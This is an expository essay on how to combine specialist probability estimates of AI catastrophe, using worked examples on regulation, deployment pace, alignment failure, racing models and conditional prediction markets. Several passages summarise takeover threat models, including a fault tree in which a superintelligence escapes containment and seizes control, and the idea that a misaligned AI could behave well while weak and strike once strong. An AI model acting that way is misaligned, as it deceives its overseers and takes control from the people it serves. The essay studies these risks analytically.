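# Linked subquestions and the difficulty of combining specialist estimates of AI catastrophe

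## The question of AI catastrophe and the fields it divides into

An AI catastrophe is civilisation-scale harm, up to and including human extinction, that advanced AI systems cause or help to cause. Estimating its probability used to be a matter for academic papers, but regulators now ask for something similar. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what those methods are. Part of the trouble is that the probability of catastrophe is a composite question, one whose answer depends on several subquestions from different fields.

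Three subquestions are enough to show the difficulty of combining specialist estimates: whether a major government passes strict regulation of advanced AI, how fast companies build and deploy more capable systems (the deployment pace), and whether alignment fails, meaning that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The answers are linked. For example, a licensing law can slow releases, which leaves engineers more time for testing, and the law may also require that testing.

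Political scientists and lawyers study how a coalition forms behind a bill, which provisions survive amendment, and whether an agency can enforce the result. The pace of deployment is closer to economics, since it depends on investment, competition and the cost of compliance. Machine-learning researchers study alignment failure by training AI systems and testing how they behave. Some people know two of these fields well, but hardly anyone does original work in all three. An economist who can work out how a licence fee affects a launch date has no special expertise in whether a training method will still work in a more capable model.

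Organisers of expert surveys deal with this by recruiting from several fields. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, sought out specialists in technical work, policy, risk management and ethics. Jackson and colleagues list five research traditions that bear on AI risk models, including reactor safety engineering and cyber risk quantification, and judge none sufficient alone. A mixed group probably has the necessary knowledge collectively, but each member may have only part of it, and someone still has to combine the parts.

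### The arithmetic of a divided question

A conditional estimate is someone's probability for one thing, assuming that another is true. P(A | B) means the probability of A if B, the condition, is true. In a made-up example with 1,000 equally likely futures, strict regulation passes in 300. Deployment is fast in 60 of those 300, so P(fast | strict) is 60/300, or 0.2. Deployment is fast in 490 of the other 700, so P(fast | not strict) is 490/700, or 0.7.

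The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

Let A be the absence of strict regulation, B fast deployment and C alignment failure. Suppose alignment fails in 98 of the 490 futures that have no strict regulation and fast deployment, a share of 0.2. The rule then gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098, which matches those 98 futures out of 1,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end civilisation, calls this kind of decomposition an accounting identity, which seems right. The rule holds whether or not the subquestions affect one another, but it doesn't help in judging whether the numbers put into it are good estimates.

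To get from conditional estimates back to an unconditional one takes the law of total probability, which adds up the different ways in which a thing can happen:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of fast deployment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.55. This is a marginal probability, the probability of one answer whatever the answers to the other subquestions. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of answers to all the subquestions. Three yes-or-no subquestions have eight combinations, and invented counts for the remaining futures complete the table.

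| Strict regulation | Deployment | Alignment fails | Alignment holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fast | 9 | 51 |
| Yes | Slow | 12 | 228 |
| No | Fast | 98 | 392 |
| No | Slow | 21 | 189 |
| All futures | | 140 | 860 |

The marginal probability of alignment failure is 0.14, and a person who asks for "the" probability of catastrophe usually wants a figure like this. But the three marginals are not enough to reconstruct the table. Multiplying them for the worst row gives 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.14, or about 0.054, while the true figure is 0.098. In general, multiplying marginals gives the correct joint probability only when the subquestions are independent, meaning that the answer to one does not change the probabilities of the others.

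Filling in the table properly takes seven numbers. The political scientist supplies one, the chance that strict regulation passes. The economist supplies two, the chance of fast deployment with the regulation and without it. The machine-learning researcher supplies four, one for each combination of regulation and pace. In the invented table, these range from 0.05 (strict regulation and slow deployment) to 0.2 (no strict regulation and fast deployment). Six of the seven numbers therefore depend on a condition from another specialist's field. The table is also simplified because influence runs only one way down the chain, whereas legislators also react to fast deployment and to accidents.

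### What division is good for

Engineers have divided questions like this for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the component failures and human errors that could together cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the safety systems that might stop it. The analysts assigned a probability to each small event and used the structure of the tree to combine them. Jackson and colleagues take the study as an inspiration, but caution that the method assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings.

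Dividing the question lets each part go to whoever knows it best. It also helps people who disagree about the whole find out where they disagree. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for the case in which an AI far more intelligent than humans seizes control from them. For this to happen, six conditions at the tree's third level must all hold, including that containment fails and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the tree to analyze a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two long-standing writers on superintelligence.

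Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions. One is whether humans contain the AI in time. Bostrom expects that an AI with bad values could behave well while weak and strike once strong, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it has learned to lie convincingly. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that humans would endorse, and about whether an AI that starts with bad values would tend to drift towards better ones. Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1 for convenience. They offer their parameter estimates only as illustrations, but their method divides a general disagreement about catastrophe into three narrower ones, each with its own arguments.

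Even in this tidy case, whether humans catch a deceptive AI depends on both how skilled it is at deceiving and how hard humans look. Baum and colleagues point out that the Bostrom–Goertzel debate covers only the AI's skill. How hard humans look is an outside variable, a factor that affects a specialist's answer but that another field studies. It depends on budgets, deadlines and possibly the law.

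### The case in which division works

The theory of judgment aggregation studies how groups turn their members' judgments into collective ones, and it has a precise account of when a composite question divides well. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, uses the example of a university department that advises a dean on tenure. A candidate deserves tenure if and only if both the teaching and the research are good enough. In the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote directly on tenure. In the premise-based procedure, they vote on teaching and research separately, and the dean derives the answer from the two results.

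Bovens and Rabinowicz's analysis rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are each right more often than not, and independently of one another, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. By their formulas, if three voters are each right 70% of the time on each point, the premise-based procedure has about a 61% chance of getting both points right. A direct vote has about a 49% chance of producing a majority of voters who are each right on both points. The premise-based procedure always has this advantage when the aim is to be right for the right reasons. If any correct verdict will do, a direct vote sometimes wins, mostly in small committees of weak judges with high standards, because mistakes can be harmless there. For example, a colleague who sees that a candidate teaches badly will correctly vote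 against tenure even after misjudging the candidate's research.

In the tenure case everybody votes on everything, but List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), assigns each premise to specialists. His example is a committee that reports on air pollution. One premise is that the average level of fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and another is that, if it does, residents run a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease. Judging the first requires evaluating air measurements, and judging the second requires understanding human physiology. Under what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure, each subgroup votes only on the premise in which it specialises, and the committee derives its conclusion from the subgroups' answers.

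Splitting the committee leaves fewer people to vote on each premise, and List calculated how much more accurate the specialists must be to make up for this. With 51 people and three premises, each subgroup has 17 members. If generalists are right 60% of the time, specialists must be right about 67% of the time for the split to be worthwhile. List calls the required gain small, which is fair in this case but less so when generalists are more accurate. If they are right 75% of the time, specialists must be right about 88% of the time.

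The choice of specialists can also determine the committee's conclusion. Suppose one expert accepts both premises, a second accepts the pollution level but rejects the link to disease, and a third rejects the level but accepts the link. If the first expert judges the level and the second judges the link, the committee concludes that the disease risk has not risen. If the third expert judges the link instead, the committee concludes that the risk has risen.

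List acknowledges in *Collective Wisdom* that this literature mostly deals with yes-or-no judgments, but Dietrich and List (2017) extend the premise-based approach to probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The simplest probabilistic version needs only the chain rule. If the air chemist assigns a probability of 0.8 to the pollution level, and the physiologist assigns 0.9 to a raised disease risk given that level, then the probability of both is 0.72. If new measurements lower the chemist's estimate to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45, and nobody has to consult the physiologist again.

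### Where the AI chain differs

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that the quality of the teaching and the quality of the research are independent of each other, and that a voter's chance of judging one correctly does not depend on the truth about either or on whether anyone judges the other correctly. They leave open what happens without these assumptions. The first assumption plainly fails for regulation, deployment pace and alignment, and it failed in older models of AI risk too. Barrett and Baum's fault tree has no numbers in it, but it already links law, timing and engineering. Boards that review risky research influence which kinds of AI developers build and whether they use containment. If self-improving AI arrives earlier, its growth could be slower and easier to contain, but there would be less opportunity to design it safely. Requiring developers to prove their safety measures mathematically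 before launch could delay the launch.

The chain rule can combine estimates for dependent subquestions, provided somebody can supply the conditional estimates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes each of its six premises conditional on the ones before it, but Carlsmith assigned all six probabilities himself. Whether different specialists can supply such estimates is a harder question, on which there are two positions.

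On one view, specialists can give conditional estimates and leave the conditions to others. A machine-learning researcher can estimate the chance of alignment failure supposing that strict regulation has passed and deployment is slow, without having an opinion on whether the regulation will pass. The political scientist and the economist estimate how likely that situation is, and the law of total probability combines these estimates. The physiologist on the pollution committee works in the same way, and is not expected to be an expert in air chemistry.

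The opposing view is that even the conditional answers need knowledge from outside the field. "Strict regulation passes" covers both a licensing regime with inspectors and a reporting duty that nobody enforces, and both a law that legislators wrote in calm and one that they rushed through after a disaster. The chance of alignment failure may differ a good deal between these cases. A researcher who gives one number for all of them has to guess which case is likely, and that is a political forecast outside the researcher's expertise. If this is right, all six conditional numbers in the example depend partly on amateur forecasts, and the chain rule combines these in the same way as expert ones. The physiologist avoids the problem because the chemist gives him a quantity, micrograms per cubic metre, that contains more or less everything he needs to know about the air. It is much less clear what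 quantity a political scientist could give a machine-learning researcher.

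## What a conditional estimate assumes about other fields

A machine-learning researcher who estimates the chance of alignment failure under fast deployment knows only one thing about the future in question, which is that the pace is fast. The condition leaves open what the law requires, how much money goes into safety research, and everything else that could change the answer. The researcher has to allow for all this somehow, and the law of total probability shows what that involves:

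P(failure | fast) = Σ P(failure | fast, c) × P(c | fast)

The sum runs over every possible state c of the outside variables. The estimate is therefore an average of judgments about AI systems, weighted by forecasts about politics or economics. In each term, the judgment is the first factor and the forecast is the second.

Suppose that regulation is the only outside variable that matters, and that it is either strict or lax. Three specialists answer the same question about fast deployment:

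| Specialist | Failure if strict | Failure if lax | Chance of strict regulation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| Third | 25% | 43% | 50% | 34% |

The first specialist's answer is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, and the second's is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. These two have identical technical views, but anybody who saw only their answers would think they disagree about AI. The first and third specialists differ on every figure that went into their answers, even though they seem to agree.

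Problems arise when someone combines the parts. Suppose the panel of specialists responsible for the political part of the question gives strict regulation a 60% chance if deployment is fast. The person assembling the overall estimate pairs this with the first specialist's 34%. If that specialist had known and accepted the panel's view, she would have answered 22%, so the assembled figure is 12 percentage points too high. It also rests on two incompatible forecasts of the same law, 60% in the political part and an unstated 20% in the technical part.

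The size of the error is the gap between the two political forecasts multiplied by the difference that regulation makes to the risk when the pace is fast: (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.12. If either difference is zero, there is no error.

One repair is to ask the specialist for the 10% and the 40% separately and let the panel supply the weight. The weight should be P(strict | fast), not P(strict), because fast deployment is evidence about whether strict regulation passed. In the previous section's table of 1,000 futures, strict regulation passes in 30% of all futures but in only 11% of those with fast deployment. Applied to the specialist's two figures, a weight of 30% gives a risk of 31%, while the correct weight of 11% gives 37%.

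Even with the right weight, the repair accounts for only one outside variable. The specialist's 10% might be an average of a 5% risk if safety research is well funded and a 25% risk if it isn't, with good funding judged three times as likely as poor funding. That judgment is a forecast about budgets, which can't be made from experiments on AI systems.

### When a specialist can ignore politics

Some outside variables make no difference once the condition holds, and then the weights don't matter. B screens off C from A when learning C does not change the probability of A for someone who already knows B, so P(A | B, C) = P(A | B) for every state of C. If fast deployment screened off regulation from alignment failure, the specialist's two figures would be equal, say 30% each, and the answer would be 30% whatever the political forecast.

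The specialist may ignore politics altogether only if the pace of deployment screens it off, meaning that politics makes no further difference to the answer once the pace is given. Otherwise, the answer can still be right if the specialist's political forecast happens to match the panel's, but nobody can tell whether it does without asking. Screening off also has to hold separately at each pace. Regulation might make no difference when deployment is slow, since developers then test thoroughly anyway, but a large difference when deployment is fast.

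Once the physiologist on List's pollution committee knows the concentration of fine particles, he hardly needs to know what caused the pollution to estimate its harm. If particles from traffic and from a power station differed in how much harm they do, he would need to know the source as well.

Deployment pace would work like the particle count if regulation only slowed deployment. A tax on computing power might come close, since it slows developers without specifying how they must build anything. But a law that requires tests before release changes which systems reach the public at any given pace. Security rules make it harder to steal a model and run it without its safeguards. The review boards that Barrett and Baum describe could forbid particular projects, move funds from riskier work to safer work, and set guidelines for publication. Two countries could deploy equally fast but face different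 risks if only one had such a board.

Actual rules seem to be mostly of this second kind. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at the Seoul AI Safety Summit all call for assessments of systemic risk. An assessment can change how a developer builds a system without changing the launch date. If these rules reduce the risk of alignment failure, a good part of the reduction would probably occur even if the pace stayed the same, so pace doesn't screen off that part.

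The risk from fast deployment may also depend on what happened before it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how quickly to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) depends only on how far above it the capability is. Firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up with them. The current pace therefore doesn't determine the current hazard, which can be high or zero even during a pause. In this model, a burst of fast deployment after three years of enforced waiting would start from a smaller distance above the threshold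 than the same burst without the wait. Releases are easy to count, but it is far from obvious how anyone would measure that distance.

In practice screening off is a matter of degree, and the product formula gives some support for keeping the fields apart. If regulation, with the pace held fixed, moves the risk only from 30% to 32%, a 40-point disagreement about how likely regulation is shifts the answer by less than one point, and no specialist's estimate is that precise. Barrett and Baum give several reasons why review boards might achieve little: it is hard to judge how risky a project is, a national board may have no say over work abroad, and it may overlook secret projects. But a specialist who leaves politics out for reasons like these has made a judgment about whether regulation works.

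### The cost of naming more conditions

If the pace alone does not screen off the rest, the assembler can add conditions until the combination does. With k yes-or-no outside variables there are 2^k combinations, and the specialist has to give a probability for each. Five variables, for example strict regulation, good security at the leading developers, generous funding for safety research, one developer with a clear lead, and an earlier accident that alarmed the public, require 32 answers for fast deployment and another 32 for slow. The other panels must supply the weights for these combinations, which takes 31 numbers for each pace because the 32 weights have to add up to 1.

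At five minutes per answer, 32 answers take the specialist two hours and forty minutes. Ten variables would require 1,024 answers and about 85 hours. Yes-or-no variables also require the fewest answers. If each of the five variables had three levels, such as weak, moderate and strict regulation, the specialist would need to give 243 answers.

Nobody would fill in such a table row by row. Some combinations are so unlikely that they can share a rough guess. Another shortcut is to assume that each variable multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, whatever the others are. Five variables then need only six numbers, a baseline and five factors. This assumes the variables don't interact, but some of them surely do. For example, funding for safety research matters more if the law requires developers to use the results.

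A Bayesian network reduces the work in a more principled way. It is a diagram with arrows running to each variable from those that directly affect it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. When modellers leave out an arrow, they assume that two variables are independent given some of the others. This shortens a table, but the shorter table is justified only if the assumption is true. Jackson and colleagues credit these networks with making dependencies explicit, but say that they are hard to scale up and that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. They judge that current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables involved in AI risk.

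Errors can also arise when specialists interpret a vague condition such as "strict regulation" differently. Suppose that, under fast deployment, the risk of alignment failure is 5% with a licensing system that has its own inspectors and 30% with only a duty to report. A specialist who assumes that strict regulation means licensing in 80% of cases arrives at the 10% of the earlier example. The political panel, however, counted any binding law as strict, and only 40% of the laws it has in mind involve licensing. For the panel's kind of strict regulation, the risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The overall risk under fast deployment is then 28% instead of 22%, even though the assembler asked for the right conditional estimates and used the right weight.

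Naming a particular statute, such as the AI Act or SB 53, makes a condition only somewhat more precise. There is no consensus on the methods of risk assessment, so two developers could both comply while doing very different work. The assembler could also write the methods into the condition, but that would double the table again.

### Models that take another field's answer as given

Published models of AI risk face the same problem, and many handle it by entering the other field's answer as a fixed number. This is better than a hidden average because a reader who doubts the number can see it and try another. But changing one number gives a sensible result only if the other numbers would stay the same.

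In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction, δ. The society should continue as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. If δ is 1%, the limit is 10, and the society should continue until rising wealth brings the value of life up to 10. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, below the current value of 6, so the society should stop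 immediately.

Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up". The same formula gives just under seven years for a δ of 1.5%, with a total risk of about 10%. If the true yearly risk were 1% under strict regulation and 2% under lax regulation, a technical specialist who thought the two equally likely might report 1.5%. An economist who entered this figure would get a recommendation of just under seven years, although the formula gives 40 years under strict regulation and zero under lax regulation.

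Jones also remarks that growth and danger probably go together, since an AI capable of transforming living standards is the kind most likely to threaten extinction. His formula allows for this only if the user changes both the growth rate and δ. Doubling δ alone, from 1% to 2%, means the society should stop the AI immediately instead of running it for 40 years. If growth also doubles, to 20%, the limit remains 10 and the society should run the AI for 20 years, with the same 55-fold gain and the same one-in-three risk. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places the published version of the paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), among works that make risk depend on the decision about growth. The total risk does depend on that decision, because society chooses the number of years, but δ stays fixed. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety, which could lower δ.

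A second model in Jones's paper separates the specialists' work better. It treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and calculates the largest risk worth taking, so the technical estimate is needed only at the end, for comparison. If AI only speeds up growth to 10%, the limit is 35% with almost logarithmic utility and 4.9% with a risk aversion of 2, at which extra consumption loses value faster. The limits also depend on medicine, rising to 57% and 29% if AI halves the ordinary death rate as well.

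Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of doom into four parts: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over decision-making, that it is misaligned, and that an AI that starts with good aims later goes wrong and resists correction. Each part is conditional on the ones before. They knew of no one who had elicited expert estimates of the four, so they use illustrative values. Setting all four to 0.5 gives a total of 19%. Treating arrival as certain and setting the other three to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%, although these values describe quite a different future.

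The safety spending an economist recommends depends heavily on the technical specialist's estimates of these risks. With logarithmic utility, growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, a society facing a 10% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance of the later failure should give up about 94% of its consumption every year to remove the danger. If both chances are 1%, the figure is about 25%.

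A single fixed number for the risk cannot represent a risk that depends on growth. In one version of Growiec and Prettner's model, misalignment strikes immediately or not at all, and its probability does not depend on growth, so faster growth only makes the gamble more attractive. With logarithmic utility, the largest acceptable probability of misalignment rises from about 9% at 5% growth to 53% at 40% growth. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, it is 0.28% at 30% growth. In another version, the yearly risk rises with consumption, and with a risk aversion of 1.5 society should never develop the technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy runs a higher risk each year but can also afford serious spending on safety sooner, so faster growth may mean fewer dangerous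 years.

Technical models, in turn, make assumptions about other fields. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, one of the six conditions for catastrophe is that humans create a "seed AI", one capable of improving itself repeatedly. The tree treats this as a yes-or-no event and doesn't include its pace. In an invented example, the seed AI has a probability of 0.8, containment and attempts at safe goals each fail with probability 0.5, and the other three conditions are certain. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.2. A law that halves the chance of a seed AI reduces this to 0.1 if nothing else changes. If the law also improves supervision, so that the two safeguards each fail with probability 0.4, the result is 0.064. If it instead drives the work into secret projects where they each fail with probability 0.7, the result is 0.196, almost the same as without the law.

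### Models of racing developers

Racing models derive developers' behaviour instead of assuming it, but they need the technical risk as an input. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A number e measures the enmity between teams, from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much capability varies between teams. The more it varies, the less a team can gain by reducing safety.

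A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With e and μ both equal to 1, the probability is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. With five teams, either halving the enmity or doubling μ lowers it to 0.6. The number of teams and their enmity are questions for economists and political scientists, while Armstrong and colleagues regard μ as largely a fact about the technology.

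They also stipulate that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Relaxing this assumption can raise the estimated risk. In a variant they do not consider, such a winner causes a disaster only with probability q. The same balancing argument then gives a disaster probability of 1 − qμ/(en), as long as teams still take some precautions. With two teams and with e and μ equal to 1, lowering q from 1 to 0.75 raises the probability of disaster from 0.5 to about 0.63, because each precaution now prevents less harm and the teams drop more of them to win. Someone combining estimates who learned that the technology was a quarter less dangerous, and scaled the original 0.5 down to about 0.38, would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

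In other racing models, the technical number determines whether regulation is a good idea at all. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can skip precautions, which makes them s times as fast but exposes them to a probability p of losing everything they have gained. In a short race, developers as a group do better with precautions if p is above 1 − 1/s. Without regulation, they imitate whoever is doing best and adopt precautions only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation improves welfare when p is between the thresholds, has no effect when p is above both, and may do harm when p is below both. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly reports that sanctioning all unsafe development reduces it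 in the middle range but leads to over-regulation when the risk is low.

If skipping precautions doubles the speed, the thresholds move to 50% and 83%, and a risk of 40% no longer justifies regulation. A policy analyst who uses this model needs engineers to estimate both the danger of skipping precautions and the time that precautions take. The thresholds do not apply to an AI catastrophe, because Han and colleagues count only the losses of the developers in the race. A disaster that also killed everybody else would justify precautions at a far lower probability.

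Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to what an assembler would want from an economist because it yields a deployment pace. In the model, two firms with equal capabilities earn more by keeping those capabilities level with safety than by racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g) × r. The effective hazard is a constant yearly hazard that summarises the danger of racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, and r is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If r is 4% a year, the hazard must be at least 2% a year when safety advances at half of full speed, and at least 1% when it advances at three quarters.

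Whether the firms hold back depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low hazards, and that pacing, their term for holding development back to let safety catch up, is the only one at high hazards. An economist therefore has to ask alignment researchers for the hazard before forecasting the pace, but the alignment researchers were waiting for that forecast before estimating the risk. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, so the economist would not know which pace to expect even with an exact figure from the alignment researchers.

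## Conditions that carry information about their causes

Legislators are more likely to regulate AI after an accident, and accidents are more likely if AI systems are hard to align. A machine-learning researcher who learned that strict regulation had passed would therefore have some evidence that alignment is hard, even before the law took effect. If she is asked to suppose that regulation passes, she could imagine learning that it passed in the usual way, or she could imagine somebody imposing it regardless of what is happening in AI. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, calls this the difference between seeing and doing. An ordinary conditional estimate, P(A | B), is about seeing, and Pearl writes P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B true.

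### A law that halves the risk but looks useless

Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. A serious incident occurs with probability 80% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Legislators learn about alignment only from incidents, and they pass strict regulation with probability 90% after an incident and 10% otherwise. Regulation then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% if alignment is hard, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% if it is easy. Regulation halves the risk of alignment failure, from 60% to 30% if alignment is hard and from 10% to 5% if it is easy. In 2,000 equally likely futures, these invented figures give the following counts.

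| Alignment | Regulation | Futures | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Passes | 740 | 222 |
| Easy | Passes | 260 | 13 |
| Hard | Does not pass | 260 | 156 |
| Easy | Does not pass | 740 | 74 |

Regulation passes in 1,000 futures, and alignment fails in 222 + 13 = 235 of them, so P(failure | regulation passed) is 23.5%. In the 1,000 futures without regulation, alignment fails in 156 + 74 = 230, so P(failure | not passed) is 23.0%. The benefit of regulation does not show in these two figures because alignment is hard in 74% of the futures with regulation but in only 26% of those without it. Anyone who saw only the two figures would think that regulation has no effect or is slightly harmful.

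Now suppose somebody imposes regulation in all 2,000 futures. An imposed law is no evidence that an incident occurred, so alignment is still hard in half of them. Alignment fails in 30% of the 1,000 hard futures and 5% of the 1,000 easy ones, which makes 350 failures and a risk of 17.5%. If somebody instead blocks regulation in all 2,000, alignment fails in 600 hard futures and 100 easy ones, which makes 700 failures and a risk of 35%.

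To derive the 23.5% from her technical views, the researcher needs the probability that alignment is hard given that regulation passed. Bayes' theorem gives this as P(passes | hard) × P(hard) / P(passes) = 0.74 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 74%. The chances of passage, 74% in hard futures and 26% in easy ones, depend on how legislators react to incidents, so she needs a theory of legislation. If regulation were equally likely to pass in hard and easy futures, she should answer 17.5% with regulation and 35% without. If it passed in 90% of hard futures and 10% of easy ones, the answers would be 27.5% and 15%, and regulation would seem to nearly double the risk. Regulation could also pass mostly when alignment is easy, perhaps because developers lobby less against rules that cost them little. If it passed in 26% of hard futures and 74% of easy ones, the answers would be 11.5% and 47%, which would greatly exaggerate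 its benefit.

Her technical views are the same in all these cases. The 17.5% for imposed regulation uses only the even chance that alignment is hard and the failure risks of 30% and 5%. She has to know what the law requires, but not why anyone would pass it. In the previous section, the hidden averages came from outside variables such as budgets. Here the answer still depends on politics, even though the uncertain quantity, how hard alignment is, belongs to the researcher's own field.

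### What policymakers and forecasters need

Someone deciding whether to regulate needs the figures for doing, 17.5% and 35%. Someone estimating the overall risk needs the figures for seeing, because the law of total probability weights each figure by how often its condition arises without intervention. The overall risk is therefore 0.5 × 23.5% + 0.5 × 23.0% = 23.25%. Using the figures for doing instead would give 0.5 × 17.5% + 0.5 × 35% = 26.25%, which is too high because it ignores that regulation tends to pass where it prevents the most failures.

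The models in the previous section differ in the same way. Growiec and Prettner multiply a chain of conditional probabilities to get a total, so these must be conditional on observing the earlier events. The society in Jones's model chooses whether to run the AI, so it needs to know the danger that choice would create.

An actual legislator would also know whether an incident had occurred. After an incident, the chance that alignment is hard is 80%, and the risk of failure is 25% with regulation and 50% without. If there has been no incident, the risk is 10% with regulation and 20% without. These risks are correct both for someone who observes the vote and for someone who decides it, because in this example a person who already knows whether an incident occurred learns nothing about alignment from the vote. The philosopher Huw Price (2011) discusses Newcomb problems, thought experiments in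 which choosing an act based on what it causes conflicts with choosing based only on what the act is evidence for. The legislator can ignore that dispute, since passing the law is the better choice either way.

### Betting on the consequences of a policy

The economist Robin Hanson says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the idea of using conditional betting markets to help make decisions goes back to an article he wrote in 1999. He later named its application to government futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would adopt whichever policies market prices indicated would serve those goals best. One example in Hanson's *Conditional Markets* is the decision whether to move troops. Traders bet on whether war will follow if the troops move and, separately, if they stay. A trader might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and nothing if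 they move and there is no war. If the troops stay, the trader gets the 30 cents back.

The bet counts only in futures where the troops move, so its price estimates a probability conditional on seeing the troops move. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) gives the example of a treaty to reduce carbon emissions. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions will be higher in the futures with a treaty even if the treaty has no effect on them. The regulation example has the same structure, with alignment in place of climate. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, made the same general point using a presidential election.

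In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025), Dynomight revived the argument and extended it to markets whose prices determine the decision. Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is then worth 40 cents. If the seller first has the coin scanned, and cancels the sale unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the trader gets a refund if the coin is the 20% one. Dynomight argues that a market that cancels bets at low prices works like a less accurate scanner.

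The order of the prices can also be wrong. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to find out about coin B before the market closes will pay more for B, because they get their money back if it turns out to always land tails. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders may agree on how a coin will land if it is flipped, but disagree about how it would have landed in the cases where it isn't. Any such rule gives them the same expected payout for the same bid, so no one can infer the disagreement from their bids.

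Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up the two-coin market and scheduled an announcement about coin B for a day before the market closed. The price of coin B soon reached 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. But the newsletter compares the experiment to gerrymandering, a real flaw in elections that takes some deliberate effort to produce. Its objections are that real traders never know the odds so exactly, and that information rarely arrives on schedule just before a decision.

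Hanson concedes that the price is badly biased, but attributes this to a particular sequence in which traders set the price, new information appears, and then someone decides. He also concedes a second case, in which each day there is an equal small chance that the market closes at once or that the organiser reveals coin B. If traders expect B to have the higher price at a sudden close, its contract pays in 59% of cases, loses in 20.5%, and is void in 20.5%. A fair price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, even moments before a decision. Hanson would avoid this by holding a separate market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting people with inside information trade and making the moment of decision clear in advance.

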